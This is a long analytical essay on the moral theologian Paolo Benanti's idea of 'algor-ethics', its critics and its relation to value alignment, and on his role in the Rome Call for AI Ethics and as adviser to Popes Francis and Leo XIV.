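# Paolo Benanti's algor-ethics and his role as Vatican adviser on artificial intelligence

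## Benanti's career and his account of technology

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is an Italian priest, a Franciscan friar of the Third Order Regular and a moral theologian who works on the ethics of technology. He popularised the word "algor-ethics", in Italian *algoretica*, for the effort to apply ethical values to how people design, build and use algorithms. He has advised Popes Francis and Leo XIV on artificial intelligence, and has served on a United Nations advisory body and Italian government committees. This work draws on a general theory of technology, most of which he set out before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He argues that humans have never lived without tools, that language is one of those tools, and that the computer is the latest form of language.

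The reasons for consulting a friar about AI are partly practical. In the Associated Press profile *The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics is a friar* (2024), Benanti described helping Pope Francis with technical terms, and recalled that Microsoft had first sought his views several years earlier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised his mix of engineering, ethics and technology. Few people can make themselves understood to both a pope and a software company. Benanti's own answer is more about the subject than about himself. He argues that engineers can certify that a car's brakes work and publish their design, but that neither step settles where the driver should go. Religious traditions have long experience with that kind of question, but so do secular philosophers, so the argument supports consulting someone like Benanti but not preferring a friar.

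Benanti studied engineering at Rome's Sapienza University but, according to the Associated Press, left one year short of the degree to join the Franciscans. Most introductions of him mention his engineering studies, and the journalist Massimo Gaggi credits his technical competence to them in *Non si vede ma è ovunque* (2026), a newspaper review of Benanti's latest book on power. His qualifications are in theology. Benanti's *Curriculum vitae* (2022) lists a first degree from the Theological Institute of Assisi in 2006, then a licentiate in 2008 and a doctorate in 2012 from the Pontifical Gregorian University, the Jesuit university in Rome.

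His prize-winning doctoral thesis, *The Cyborg*, dealt with the human body in the age of the "posthuman", the idea that technology may alter human beings so much that the old category no longer fits them. Through the early 2010s he published mainly on bioethics, including dying, drugs that sharpen the mind, and brain technology in national defence. He first published on algorithms in 2015, with an article on moral calculation, and on artificial intelligence in 2016, though he was still writing on bioethics in 2017, when he published a book on laboratory-grown meat. He came to AI from the ethics of altering bodies, and brought from that field the habit of asking what a technique does to the person who uses it.

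Benanti teaches moral philosophy at LUISS, a private university in Rome. The speaker biography for the Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference* at the University of Notre Dame lists him as an associate professor at LUISS and gives his years at the Gregorian as 2008 to 2025. Georgetown University's Berkley Center gives the same dates in its profile *Paolo Benanti*, and Gaggi wrote in June 2026 that he had moved, so the online biographies that still place him at the Gregorian are out of date. Both American biographies put his start there a year too early. According to his own curriculum vitae, he began teaching in October 2008 at two smaller institutions, in Assisi and Anagni, and joined the Gregorian a year later. He also teaches the ethics of technology at Seattle University in the United States, and the conference organiser DLD lists him as adjunct faculty there in its profile *Paolo Benanti*.

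### The techno-human condition

Benanti cites his book *Homo Faber: The Techno-Human Condition* (2018) for his starting claim, though he had already used the phrase "techno-human condition" as the title of an Italian book in 2016. He means that humans have always dealt with their surroundings through tools, so nobody can write the history of human beings and the history of their technology separately. The phrase does not refer to the digital age or to any particular set of threatening machines. Archaeologists named the Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age, after its chipped stones, and Benanti finds the name apt because the first industry appears with the first humans.

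This leaves open why humans are like that. The best-known answer comes from the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, a leading figure in the philosophical anthropology of the first half of the twentieth century. Gehlen described humans as deficient beings. He argued that they lack the specialised organs that fit other animals to a particular environment, so no natural environment suits them, and they would die out if they had only their bodies to rely on. They therefore have to construct a place for themselves, using tools to compensate for what their bodies lack.

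Benanti doubts that a lack could be the source of human inventiveness. This is a fair doubt, since many badly equipped species have gone extinct. He proposes instead that humans experience and intend more than their bodies can hold or carry out, and that they express this surplus through technology. His example is a student at a lecture, who uses a pen and notebook to record more than memory can retain.

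Gehlen could have used the same example. A memory too small for the lecture is a deficiency, and Benanti himself calls it insufficient. The gap between what a person experiences and what the body can retain can be described as a lack in the body or a surplus of experience, and it is hard to think of an observation that would decide between the two descriptions. In *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere* (2026), the philosopher Sebastiano Maffettone even lists Gehlen among the sources of the surplus idea, with Max Scheler and Helmuth Plessner. Maffettone has written a book with Benanti, so he is not an independent reviewer.

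The reversal changes the attitude towards technology. A healthier creature would do without tools if they were crutches, but giving them up would be a loss if they express something in human nature. Benanti calls technology a gift. Maffettone contrasts him with Martin Heidegger, who saw modern technology as an all-pervading imposition. Benanti instead asks whether each innovation improves the human condition, and counts it as progress only if it does.

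Benanti also draws a sharper line between humans and animals than he needs, since a large difference of degree would serve his purpose just as well. He writes that other species get from their genes what humans get from artefacts. But chimpanzees strip sticks to fish for termites, and Benanti grants that they may plan ahead when they do it.

### Language as a technology

Benanti holds that language is itself a technology, the first that humans invented for communicating and still the most powerful. He develops the idea in *La grande invenzione* ("The Great Invention", 2021), which runs from cave paintings to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. When presenting the book, Benanti (2021) said that people live in language so constantly that they stop noticing it, as a fish does not notice water.

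Benanti takes much of his argument about language from the Israeli linguist Daniel Dor, who describes it as a means of instructing another person's imagination. A speaker divides the continuous flow of experience into named points, such as anger or trust, and strings the names together. The listener uses them to imagine something they have not lived through, and that perhaps nobody has. This lets people talk about what is distant in space or time, and it makes hypotheses, myths, laws and lies possible. Benanti calls language a technology because people had to build it before they could use it, it changes through use, and it spreads as other technologies do, with experts, innovators, guardians and abusers. He therefore classes it with the book and the telephone rather than with social institutions such as the family or mental capacities such as vision.

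Benanti treats language as the product of a technology, which is a minority position on an open question. Most linguists of the last century would have grouped language with vision, as an innate capacity. An essay in the Italian cultural magazine Doppiozero describes the dispute. Noam Chomsky and the mainstream of twentieth-century linguistics treat language as the expression of innate rules, while a more recent line that includes Dor and the American linguist Daniel Everett treats it as the product of a technology. Children in every known society learn to speak, but many societies never developed writing. This fits the idea that speech is a capacity and writing an invention, although a very old and useful invention might also have reached every society.

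Little of Benanti's later argument depends on this, because his claims about the present concern writing, printing and computing, which nobody disputes are inventions. He tells their history as a series of changes in one technology. Writing moved words from sound to sight and made them last. Printing fixed them in regular lines of ready-made type and produced identical copies, so that a book, once a record of someone speaking, became an object with a title page as its label. Computers now process language as well as store it.

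Benanti relies on the American historian Alfred W. Crosby to show that such changes affect how people think. Crosby argued that Europeans came to dominate the modern world because they had learned to treat reality as something to measure, a habit that came before their science and machinery. Gunners, mapmakers, bankers and colonial administrators all worked with quantities. Maps presented space as measurable distance, and the mechanical clock introduced hours of fixed length to replace hours that were longer in summer than in winter. Benanti ties this shift closely to print. He thinks readers who were used to uniform characters on a uniform page came to divide the world into uniform units too, which eventually led to Newton's absolute space and time.

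The dates do not fit very well with Benanti's account, which reads as though print set off the new mentality. Mechanical clocks were striking the hours in European towns in the fourteenth century, about a hundred years before Gutenberg's press. Ramon Llull, whom Benanti names among the religious thinkers who contributed to the new mentality, died early in that same century. Benanti himself accepts Crosby's point that the change had been developing for centuries before Copernicus and Galileo. It is more plausible that print sped up and spread a way of thinking that merchants, navigators and clockmakers already had reasons to adopt. That weakens his parallel between printing and the digital revolution, which he puts on the same scale. If the demand for measurement came partly from trade and navigation, a study of how computers affect thought also has to ask who wants the computing done, and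 for what purpose.

### From calculation to decision

Benanti's history of the computer starts with mathematics. Machines that could solve differential equations quickly took people to the moon and helped to build the atomic bomb, and he counts both as products of language in its computed form. The early machines wasted processing time and were slow to access data. In 1944 the mathematician Herman Goldstine estimated that a hard equation would take thirty minutes, twenty-eight of them spent preparing punched cards. Benanti sees time-sharing, cloud computing, big data and finally modern AI as successive fixes for these problems.

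The success came with the illusion that turning a human problem into statistics and equations solves it. The bookseller's description of Benanti and Maffettone's *Noi e la macchina* (2024) repeats the warning. Benanti says that computers gave people control over matter in the twentieth century and now allow some people to control others. Three of his books deal with this change.

Benanti published *Le macchine sapienti* ("The Knowing Machines") in 2018, a year after two articles on the future of work beside what he called *machina sapiens*, a counterpart to *Homo sapiens*. *Oracoli* ("Oracles"), also from 2018, is subtitled "between algor-ethics and algocracy". Algocracy means rule by algorithm, in which automated systems in effect make the decisions about people. A bank employee may still sign every loan refusal, but if the employee always follows the software's recommendation, the software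 is in effect making the decision. The essayist Pier Marrone also used the term in *Democrazia oscura e algocrazia* (2020). Benanti added the opposing term, algor-ethics, to name a response to this danger.

Benanti's *Human in the Loop* (2022) takes its title from an engineering term for a system in which a person must approve a machine's action or can override it. In his abstract for *Algorethics*, an Oxford colloquium held by the Institute for Ethics in AI, he writes that AI already works in the background when people search the internet, apply for loans or look for jobs, and that most of them do not notice it. He therefore asks which decisions a machine may take without human control, and how to deal with the harm when delegating those decisions goes wrong.

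### Whether any tool is neutral

From this Benanti concludes that technology is never neutral. He usually uses language as his example. In *Le tecnologie del linguaggio nelle sue evoluzioni* (2024), he writes that people can use words to reach a neighbour's deepest thoughts and enter into dialogue, but also to lie and construct an enemy. He calls language "deeply ambiguous", as is every technology. He makes the same point about the first club someone picked up in a cave, which could be a tool or a weapon.

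This does not work as an argument against neutrality. Someone who thinks tools are neutral will agree that a club can do good or harm, and will say that the responsibility therefore lies with whoever is holding it. People who blame shootings entirely on the shooter reason from the same premise. Benanti sometimes comes close to their conclusion, as when he says that the use of technology depends on human hearts and decisions. A branch lying in a cave also had no designer to build values into it.

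Benanti makes a better point elsewhere when he observes that every communication technology does some things efficiently, does others badly and cannot do the rest. A printing press makes it cheap to send one text to thousands of readers but does nothing for a private conversation. This bias is real, whatever the printer intends. If Benanti is right that print led Europeans to think in quantities, it did so even among people who read quite different books. But such a bias need not be a moral one. No printer set out to change how Europeans thought, and a spoon can be better for soup than for steak without having values.

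The case is much stronger for software, because someone does decide how it works. According to the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, in *KI-Berater des Papstes* (2026), Benanti told a German newspaper that a person who pays 1,000 to 1,500 euros for a phone owns the aluminium and glass but holds only a licence for the software. The company still owns the software and can use it to dictate how the buyer uses the phone. Toolmakers of the past had no such control over a hammer after selling it. Maffettone reports a similar example from *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination", 2026), in which car buyers in the near future acquire a licence to use a car more than the car itself. Gaggi relates that in the same book Benanti describes recommendation algorithms and personalised filters that shape how users think and choose.

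Training data give another example. Benanti told the Associated Press that data which leave people out will produce choices that leave people out. A well-meaning loan officer who relies on a score from a system trained on such data will pass its bias on to the applicant. The ambiguity of use hardly matters here, because the bias was in the tool before the officer used it.

"No tool is neutral" is therefore true of every tool only in the weak sense that each makes some actions easier than others. The claim that a tool carries its maker's values or interests has to be shown for each tool, and Benanti can show it far better for licensed software and systems trained on selected data than for clubs or language. If the only problem were that tools can be used well or badly, the remedy would be to educate users and leave the algorithms alone. A programme for putting ethics into the design of algorithms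 depends on examples like the phone and the loan score, where the tool itself can be shown to carry its maker's values or interests.

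## What algor-ethics asks of machines, and the objections to it

If the maker of a loan score can build a bias into it, perhaps the maker could also build in moral values. Algor-ethics started as a proposal of that kind. The word joins "algorithm" and "ethics", and Benanti was using it in public by May 2018, when he spoke at TEDxRoma. *Algor-Ethics* (Benanti, 2018) called for a universal language that would make moral value understandable to a machine and keep the machine at the service of people.

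Benanti may not be the only person to have coined the term. In *Algoretica e Informatica giuridica*, the legal philosopher Luigi Lombardi Vallauri (2022) looks back on his work in legal computing since the 1970s and describes what he himself has called *algoretica*. The Italian words *algoritmo* and *etica* blend easily, so both men could have arrived at the term separately. The idea is older than the word. Calì, in *Algoritmi e processo decisionale*, calls Benanti's *Le macchine sapienti* the first Italian monograph almost wholly about the ethics of intelligent machines, but adds that a counterpart appeared in English years earlier, Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* (2011). Machine ethics is the research field that tries to give machines ethical principles to act on.

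Benanti uses "algor-ethics" for two different undertakings, and a society could do very well at one and badly at the other. In the narrow sense, engineers put values into a form that a machine can process, so that it can handle ethically sensitive choices. In the broad sense, a whole society examines what its algorithms are for and sets limits on them. He combined the two in a 2024 lecture at the University of Notre Dame, ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, where he described algor-ethics as a new chapter of ethics that humans have to write and the machine has to execute.

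### Turning values into numbers

Benanti explained the engineering side most fully to SIR, an Italian Catholic news agency, around the time he joined a government group of AI experts. In *Algor-ethics to ensure that machines remain at the service of man*, he starts from an ambiguity in the word "value". A machine bases its decisions on numerical values, so ethical values have no effect on it until somebody converts them. Ethics has principles, evaluations and norms, so algor-ethics would need "tables of values, principles and norms translated into the language of machines". In FBK Magazine's *Artificial intelligence changes the way we do all things* (2020), an interview for a research foundation in Trento, he similarly defined algor-ethics as algorithmic tools for managing the ethically sensitive side of AI. QuotidianoPiù (2022) also reports his view that machines must be able to compute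 and execute ethical judgement.

None of this explains how to do the translation, which is the hard part. Fairness in lending is one example, though not Benanti's. One definition of fairness requires the program to refuse the same share of creditworthy applicants in two neighbourhoods. The lender can calculate the gap between the two refusal rates and adjust the program until it is small enough. Another definition requires the program to approve the same share of all applicants in each neighbourhood. If people in one neighbourhood repay more often, a program that predicted repayment perfectly would meet the first definition but fail the second. Someone has to choose which definition to put in the table, since it can hold either.

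Benanti proposes to "insinuate" a kind of uncertainty into the machine. In doubtful cases, it should ask a human being, whom he calls the bearer of the ethical code, to validate the decision. He wants machines that can do more than answer yes or no, and that look for the best solution together with a person.

He has good reason for this, because many human choices have several acceptable answers, and a machine that always gives only one hides the others. As he pointed out to FBK Magazine, two doctors may prescribe different treatments for the same patient without either being wrong.

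He also told SIR that outside bodies should certify these machines, and asked, without answering, whether algorithms should remain "black boxes" protected by copyright or become transparent "crystal" ones. Neither interview contains a checklist of properties, such as adaptability or suitable goals, for inspecting a finished product.

Benanti's standard example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting someone at a crossing and must choose whom to sacrifice. He asks who would pay 130,000 euros for a car that might sacrifice its buyer to save strangers, and he worries that economic interests, rather than ethical reflection, will decide the matter. He says that Germany values the passenger's life and the pedestrian's equally, while the position in the United States is less clear.

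This example fits his own proposal poorly, because half a second before a collision there is no time to consult anybody, so registering doubt does not help. People have to settle the rule before the car goes on sale. A programmer could write the German principle as an equal weight for each person, but that would not settle a case where one passenger and one pedestrian face the same risk. Referral to a human suits slower decisions, such as loans, hiring or medical treatment.

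### When to refer a decision to a person

An invented example, not taken from Benanti, shows how referral could work. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs 1,000 euros, a human review costs 50, and the reviewer is always right. If the program has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expected cost of letting it decide is 1,000 × *p*, so review is cheaper when *p* is above 5%. The program would therefore decide a case itself at 97% confidence, where the expected cost is 30 euros, and refer it at 80% confidence, where the expected cost is 200.

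Engineers were building classifiers with this kind of "reject option" decades before anyone spoke of algor-ethics, so this part needs no new science, but the numbers it relies on are a problem.

The 1,000-euro figure reflects a moral judgement about whose losses count, which someone has to make before doing the calculation. A bank that turns away a good customer loses some interest, but the customer may lose a house. If the bank put that harm at 5,000 euros, the threshold would fall to 1% and the program would have to refer the 97% case too.

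The confidence figure may also be wrong. If the program is right in only 90 of every 100 cases that it marks as 97% certain, the real expected cost is 100, twice the price of a review, but the program will still decide alone. The bank can check past confidence figures against its records, but only for the loans it granted, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It is therefore least able to count wrongful refusals, the mistakes that hurt applicants most.

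A reviewer who misses half of the program's errors does half as much good for the same 50 euros, which raises the sensible threshold to 10%. Benanti gives a reason to expect such lapses. In the ThinkND lecture, he borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking, and he fears that fluent AI will engage only the fast kind. A tired loan officer may respond to a confident recommendation in this way, and the bank would then have algocracy despite its referral procedure.

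Even with perfect figures and an alert reviewer, this method handles only doubt about facts, such as whether an applicant will repay. Benanti wants machines to stop at an *ethical* doubt. A program might be 99% sure, and correct, that a seriously ill applicant will default, but that figure would not prompt anyone to ask whether a bank should be using medical records. It seems practicable for engineers to list the ethically sensitive kinds of case in advance and send all of them to a person, whatever the program's confidence. But the machine would then only be matching cases against the list, because the people who wrote it would already have done the doubting.

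### Brakes and destinations

Benanti's best argument for the broad sense uses the example of a car whose brakes work but whose destination nobody has settled. He presented it at a meeting of Jews, Christians and Muslims and published it in 2023. He says that precaution and transparency are not enough, and neither is an engineers' ethic that makes sure a product meets its standards, since designing a weapon well does not make it less dangerous.

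Benanti deals with precaution too quickly, treating it as a matter of production standards. People who invoke the precautionary principle usually want to hold back a technology while serious harm remains possible and the evidence is incomplete. Their concern bears directly on whether to go ahead with the technology at all.

The argument succeeds against standards and transparency, since a video platform could pass every security audit, publish its code, and still aim to keep teenagers watching until three in the morning. But it applies equally to tables of values inside the machine if they only restrain how it pursues a goal its owner has already chosen. Benanti concludes that society needs "ethical guardrails", but the metaphor has the same gap, because a guardrail keeps a car on the road without determining where the road leads. He does not expect religions to supply a ready-made goal either,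 because in his view humankind has to decide for itself.

Benanti is more specific about method in the ThinkND lecture, where he retells an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In 1980, Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over a parkway to Jones Beach, near New York, built too low for buses. This kept out people without cars, and so in practice most people who were not white and middle class. Benanti acknowledges that critics dispute the story, but he uses it to teach the habit of asking how a new technology redistributes power, so that the people it affects can make a political decision about it.

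His other example is Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which painted an insect inside its urinals and, by his rough figures, halved the cost of cleaning the men's toilets. Signs asking men to keep the place clean had achieved nothing. Benanti worries that conversational AI could steer people in the same way, continuously and on a large scale. A referral rule would help little here, because the machine may not be uncertain and the person may not notice that anyone has made a decision.

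By 2025 this wider concern had become the main one. In *The Time is Out of Joint*, a lecture he gave on receiving an honorary doctorate in Reggio Calabria, Benanti (2025) recalls how Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers in July 2009. A publisher without the rights had put them on sale, and Amazon refunded 99 cents a copy. The Kindles carried out Amazon's commands, and the question was who should have the power to give them. Benanti wants schools and universities to teach why people design algorithms as they do and what values they put into them. He also calls for a widely shared culture of algor-ethics to "tame" computational power, but he sets no design requirements for machines.

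### Machidon's objection

Octavian Machidon, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, has made the most direct criticism. In *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), he examines recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show each user. He concludes that building ethical principles into them is necessary but not enough.

Benanti argues in part that these systems reduce a person to a profile, because they base recommendations on behavioural data and leave out whatever the data do not capture. This is true but does not prove much by itself, since a doctor's chart also reduces a patient to a few measurements, and patients mostly welcome it.

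The argument from incentives is much stronger. Platforms earn money from attention, so they tune their recommendations to hold it. Machidon cites 2023 research by Amnesty International that found TikTok disproportionately showed distressing material to users who had expressed an interest in mental health. Designers could counter this by adding unexpected items, showing a wider range of views, introducing randomness, or letting users choose between recommendation methods. But he thinks companies are unlikely to adopt measures that conflict with their business model. He therefore wants laws that impose safeguards, more research on how recommendations affect people, and lessons on AI in schools.

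This refutes the idea that better code would be enough, but Benanti does not seem to have held it, even in his early interviews. He was already asking for certification bodies, and he told FBK Magazine that launching ethical petitions and expecting results does not work, because somebody has to watch over the social pact. Machidon's introduction describes algor-ethics as bringing human values into every stage from research to governance, but his objection targets the narrower task of putting principles into design. Machidon's remedies, law and education, are close to what Benanti means by algor-ethics in the broad sense.

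So the broad sense of algor-ethics remains defensible, but it becomes very hard to define. If it includes regulation, schooling, certification and political debate, almost any sensible AI policy would qualify, and it is difficult to say what would count as algor-ethics failing.

### How it compares with value alignment

Machidon links algor-ethics to value alignment, the technical and philosophical work of making AI systems act according to human values. In its narrow sense, algor-ethics is nearly the same project, but the methods differ. Benanti's tables suggest that someone writes the values down first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Nobody has to write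 the values down. They are implicit in thousands of small choices, which makes them hard to inspect or change afterwards.

Machidon dislikes that rigidity and prefers methods such as Nvidia's SteerLM. Its developers train a model on examples labelled for particular attributes, and a user can then adjust those attributes while the model is running. This makes the values visible again, much as Benanti's tables would. But the adjustments serve whoever is allowed to make them. On a video platform that would probably be the company, and Machidon has just explained why companies will not make the right adjustments.

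Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Machidon also discusses, is closer to Benanti's doubting machine. The machine is not told what a person wants and has to infer it from what the person does. Unlike the loan program, it is uncertain about the goal itself. The weakness of this approach is that behaviour is poor evidence of what people value. Machidon cites a Mozilla project in which YouTube users reported videos they regretted watching, a disproportionate share of which YouTube had recommended to them. A machine that learned only from what these users watched would infer that they wanted more of the same.

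Neither approach settles whose values to use. Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, has argued for principles that people with different moral outlooks can endorse. Machidon fears that this leads to relativism, since cultures understand fairness differently. This objection seems unfair to Gabriel, because people can agree on a rule for different reasons without believing that all moralities are equally true.

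In *Macchinazioni*, the legal philosopher Amato asks, conversely, whether algor-ethics and similar programmes bring back natural law, the doctrine that some moral norms follow from human nature and bind everyone. A Catholic moral theologian might not mind that description, but many of the engineers and governments who would have to adopt a "universal language" for machines reject the doctrine. When FBK Magazine asked Benanti about a globally shared ethics, he answered that the ethics of virtues wins much wider acceptance than an ethics of rules. He is probably right, since most cultures admire justice and honesty. But virtues depend on judgement in the particular case, which makes them the hardest part of ethics to put in a table.

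### Whether anyone has built it

No one seems to have published a system built and measured under the name algor-ethics. The most detailed attempt at a design is conceptual. *Technological Sustainability and Artificial Intelligence Algor-ethics* (Mantini, 2022) divides the making of an AI system into five stages, from collecting data to presenting results, and matches them with attitudes that echo the Beatitudes in the Gospel of Matthew. Poverty of spirit goes with the data, as a reminder that they capture only a small part of anyone's life. Meekness goes with the model, hunger and thirst for the truth with the learning process, and peacemaking with validation, where designers have to trade off conflicting demands.

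The advice about data is sound, and a designer who followed it might well catch an error that others would miss. But these are attitudes for designers, and an inspector cannot tell from a finished program whether its makers were meek. Machidon observes that AI ethics in general lacks standard methods of evaluation. He suggests measuring results, such as whether a recommender system reduces bias, widens what users see or restricts their autonomy. Benanti's proposal to refer doubtful cases would be fairly easy to test this way. A bank could run the same loan program with and without the rule, and an outside body could count the unfair refusals in each, after agreeing with the bank on what makes a refusal unfair.

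## The Rome Call and the work of advising two popes

On 28 February 2020, within two years of Benanti's talk at TEDxRoma, the word "algor-ethics" appeared in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge that Microsoft and IBM signed with a Vatican academy. It also appeared that day in an address that Pope Francis had prepared for the academy. Benanti already held Vatican posts by then, though they were more modest than the phrase "papal adviser" suggests.

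Benanti became a corresponding member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican academy for bioethics and related questions, in 2018, and an ordinary member in 2021. In 2019 he became a consultor, or outside expert adviser, to the Pontifical Council for Culture, which Francis merged into a larger department, the Dicastery for Culture and Education, in 2022. He is also scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis set up in 2021 to promote the Rome Call.

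The press has called Benanti the pope's personal adviser on AI, but none of these posts is that role. A Kathpress headline used the description in 2026, when Leo XIV was pope. It may well be accurate, but informal advice leaves few documents, so it is hard to tell which sentences in papal texts or which papal decisions he influenced.

### What the signatories signed

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a short document with sections on ethics, education and rights. Its first signatories were the Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government, through its innovation ministry. The document relies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and never mentions God, which presumably made it easier for a software company and a government to sign.

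Under ethics, the signatories declare that algorithms must not discriminate against people on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. Under education, they want curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, and offline services for elderly people during the digital transition. The section on rights, which is the most specific, calls for new regulation of technologies that put human rights at greater risk, such as facial recognition. It also raises the idea of a "duty of explanation", which would let people affected by an algorithm's decision learn the criteria behind it and the algorithm's purpose.

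The Rome Call lists six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Some are too general to exclude much. Transparency requires only that AI systems be explainable "in principle", so a system that nobody can explain in practice could still comply. Reliability requires that AI systems be able to work reliably, which no software company would dispute.

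Just before this list, the signatories use "algor-ethics" in two senses, as Benanti does in his own writing. An "algor-ethical" vision is "an approach of ethics by design", which has to start at the beginning of an algorithm's development. "Algor-ethics" then means the ethical *use* of AI, as the six principles define it.

The Rome Call leaves out Benanti's most distinctive proposal, however. Its six principles don't require machines to register doubt or refer difficult cases to a person, or engineers to turn values into numbers. The duty of explanation is closer to his thinking, because it covers an algorithm's purpose as well as its workings. But the signatories only agreed that it would be essential to *consider* such a duty.

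### Who wrote the Call

People who introduce Benanti often credit him with helping to draft the Rome Call. This is plausible, since the text uses his term "algor-ethics" and Microsoft has consulted him. But the document has no named author, and any member of the Academy who had read his work could have added the term.

Benanti describes his own role modestly. In a 2026 interview with Decode39, *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, he lists the Call as the first important step in the Vatican's work on AI and says he contributed to that work as scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation. The foundation did not exist when the first signatories met in Rome, so any part he had in the original text came before he held that post.

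His work as the Call's interpreter is much better documented. The university laboratory that published *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics* also produced a podcast in which he explained the pun in the foundation's name. Programmers in Silicon Valley like to compare themselves to the artists of Renaissance Florence, he said, so he suggested the spelling "RenAIssance", for an AI that has human beings at its centre. He called the Rome Call an attempt at a blueprint for it. The laboratory is a joint venture of the University of Notre Dame and IBM, one of the Call's first signatories, so he was speaking to a sympathetic host.

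Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, was the public face of the negotiations. In Vatican News' *PAV marks first anniversary of Rome Call AI document* (2021), Paglia announced that a channel of dialogue was open with the other monotheistic religions. On this evidence, Benanti supplied the key word and much of the explanation, but calling him the Call's author or chief negotiator would be a guess.

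### Other religions join

That dialogue led to a second signing. On 10 January 2023, representatives of Judaism, Christianity and Islam signed the Call at the Vatican. L'Osservatore Romano's *The life and future of a human being must not be left* (2023) reports that the Academy and the RenAIssance Foundation promoted the event. Benanti gave the keynote address just before the signing. FAO's *AI Ethics* quotes the call for a language that can translate moral values into "something computable for the machine".

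Francis then received the delegation and described algor-ethics as "ethical reflection on the use of algorithms", which he wanted to see more of in public debate. That same day, Benanti had presented it as an engineering task rather than a subject for discussion. Nobody seems to have minded the difference, and the vagueness probably helped, since religious leaders can join a public debate more easily than they can write technical specifications.

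Francis, thinking of asylum claims, also told the delegation that it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm. His position goes well beyond the document they had just signed, because a ministry could use an explainable, unbiased, reliable and secure program to reject asylum seekers, make a named official responsible for it, and still argue that it had kept all six principles.

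In July 2024, Buddhist leaders and representatives of several other religions signed the Call in Hiroshima. Benanti presented an addendum there on the governance of generative AI, which produces text and images and was hardly discussed in public when the first signatories met in 2020. The addendum is the clearest case of Benanti adding to the Call's content in his own name.

Religious bodies such as a rabbinate or a Buddhist federation do not build AI products, so their signatures brought no new product under the Call's principles. The signatures are some evidence against the suspicion that algor-ethics is Catholic natural law in disguise, because the signatories do not accept Catholic doctrine. But they agreed only to general principles such as impartiality and reliability, and might well have disagreed about a table of values detailed enough for a machine to use.

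### Whether the pledge binds anyone

The Call remains open to new members, and Benanti names Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce among the companies that joined later. According to the Rome Call website, an organisation that wants to endorse it must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them and involve other potential signatories, commit to reporting what it has done, and publicise the Call in its own field. It should also have done nothing incompatible with the principles. In return, it may join a network of like-minded organisations, and the website displays its endorsement.

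The website mentions no auditor, no deadline for reports and no penalty for a member that breaks its commitments. Two of the four duties are to spread the Call itself, which an organisation could do with a conference and a press release.

The organisers also describe the pledge in stronger terms than the signed text supports. In the web summary *The call*, they write that signatories commit to "follow and comply with" the principles, whereas in the document the sponsors express a desire to work together to promote them. The website's version of the transparency principle is also stronger. It requires AI systems to be understandable to everyone, which few large language models, if any, could achieve, while the signed text requires only that they be explainable in principle. If a journalist accused a company of breaking the website's version, the company could point to the document it had signed.

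It is also hard to show that the Call has changed any product. The statements that FAO published for the first anniversary are general. Its director-general declared the organisation fully committed, and Microsoft recalled joining the Academy to honour the six principles. IBM has pointed out that the same six principles also appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency, so its pledge in Rome may have repeated what it had already told its customers it was doing.

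In June 2020, less than four months after IBM signed the Call, the company's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. The signatories had singled out facial recognition, but the letter is not evidence that the Call influenced IBM's decision. Krishna wrote it during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, presented the decision as a matter of racial justice and cited IBM's own principles. The Call may still have strengthened the position of people inside IBM who already wanted to stop offering the software.

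Critics have long argued that companies sign such pledges for the publicity. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, popularised the charge of "ethics washing" in 2019. He argued that industry encourages ethical debate to delay binding law. He was criticising the group's own guidelines for trustworthy AI, but the Rome Call is open to the same criticism and has fewer mechanisms for answering it.

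Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, made a sharper version of this argument in Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). He said that profit-driven technology giants would manipulate and bypass any code of ethics, and asked who had abided by all the fine charters of human rights. He spoke of codes in general and did not mention the Rome Call. His alternative is a change in the human heart, which would be even harder to verify than compliance with a pledge.

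Defenders can reply that nobody offered the Call as a substitute for law. The signatories wrote that legal regulations are in some cases "absolutely indispensable", and Benanti did not expect petitions to work on their own. A public promise can also be useful before any law exists, because employees and reporters can hold a company to it. This is a fair defence of pledges, but it works only if the promise is specific enough to break. If the Call had made the duty of explanation binding, a signatory that refused to tell rejected applicants what its loan algorithm was designed to achieve would be easy to criticise. As the Call stands, the company could say that it was still considering that duty.

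### The word in Francis's speeches

Francis used "algor-ethics" in several major texts, and his meaning shifted a little each time. In his address to the Academy's assembly in February 2020, which Paglia read because the pope was unwell, he used it to mean the ethical development of algorithms. He hoped it could bring the principles of Catholic social teaching, such as human dignity and solidarity, into digital technology. This is fairly close to Benanti's engineering sense, although Francis expected the work to come from dialogue between disciplines and did not mention tables of values.

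Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to AI. In it he repeated the phrase about the ethical development of algorithms, added that values should shape the direction of new technologies, and asked governments for a binding international treaty on AI. The treaty request helps the defenders of the Rome Call, since its most prominent supporter evidently did not think voluntary principles would suffice.

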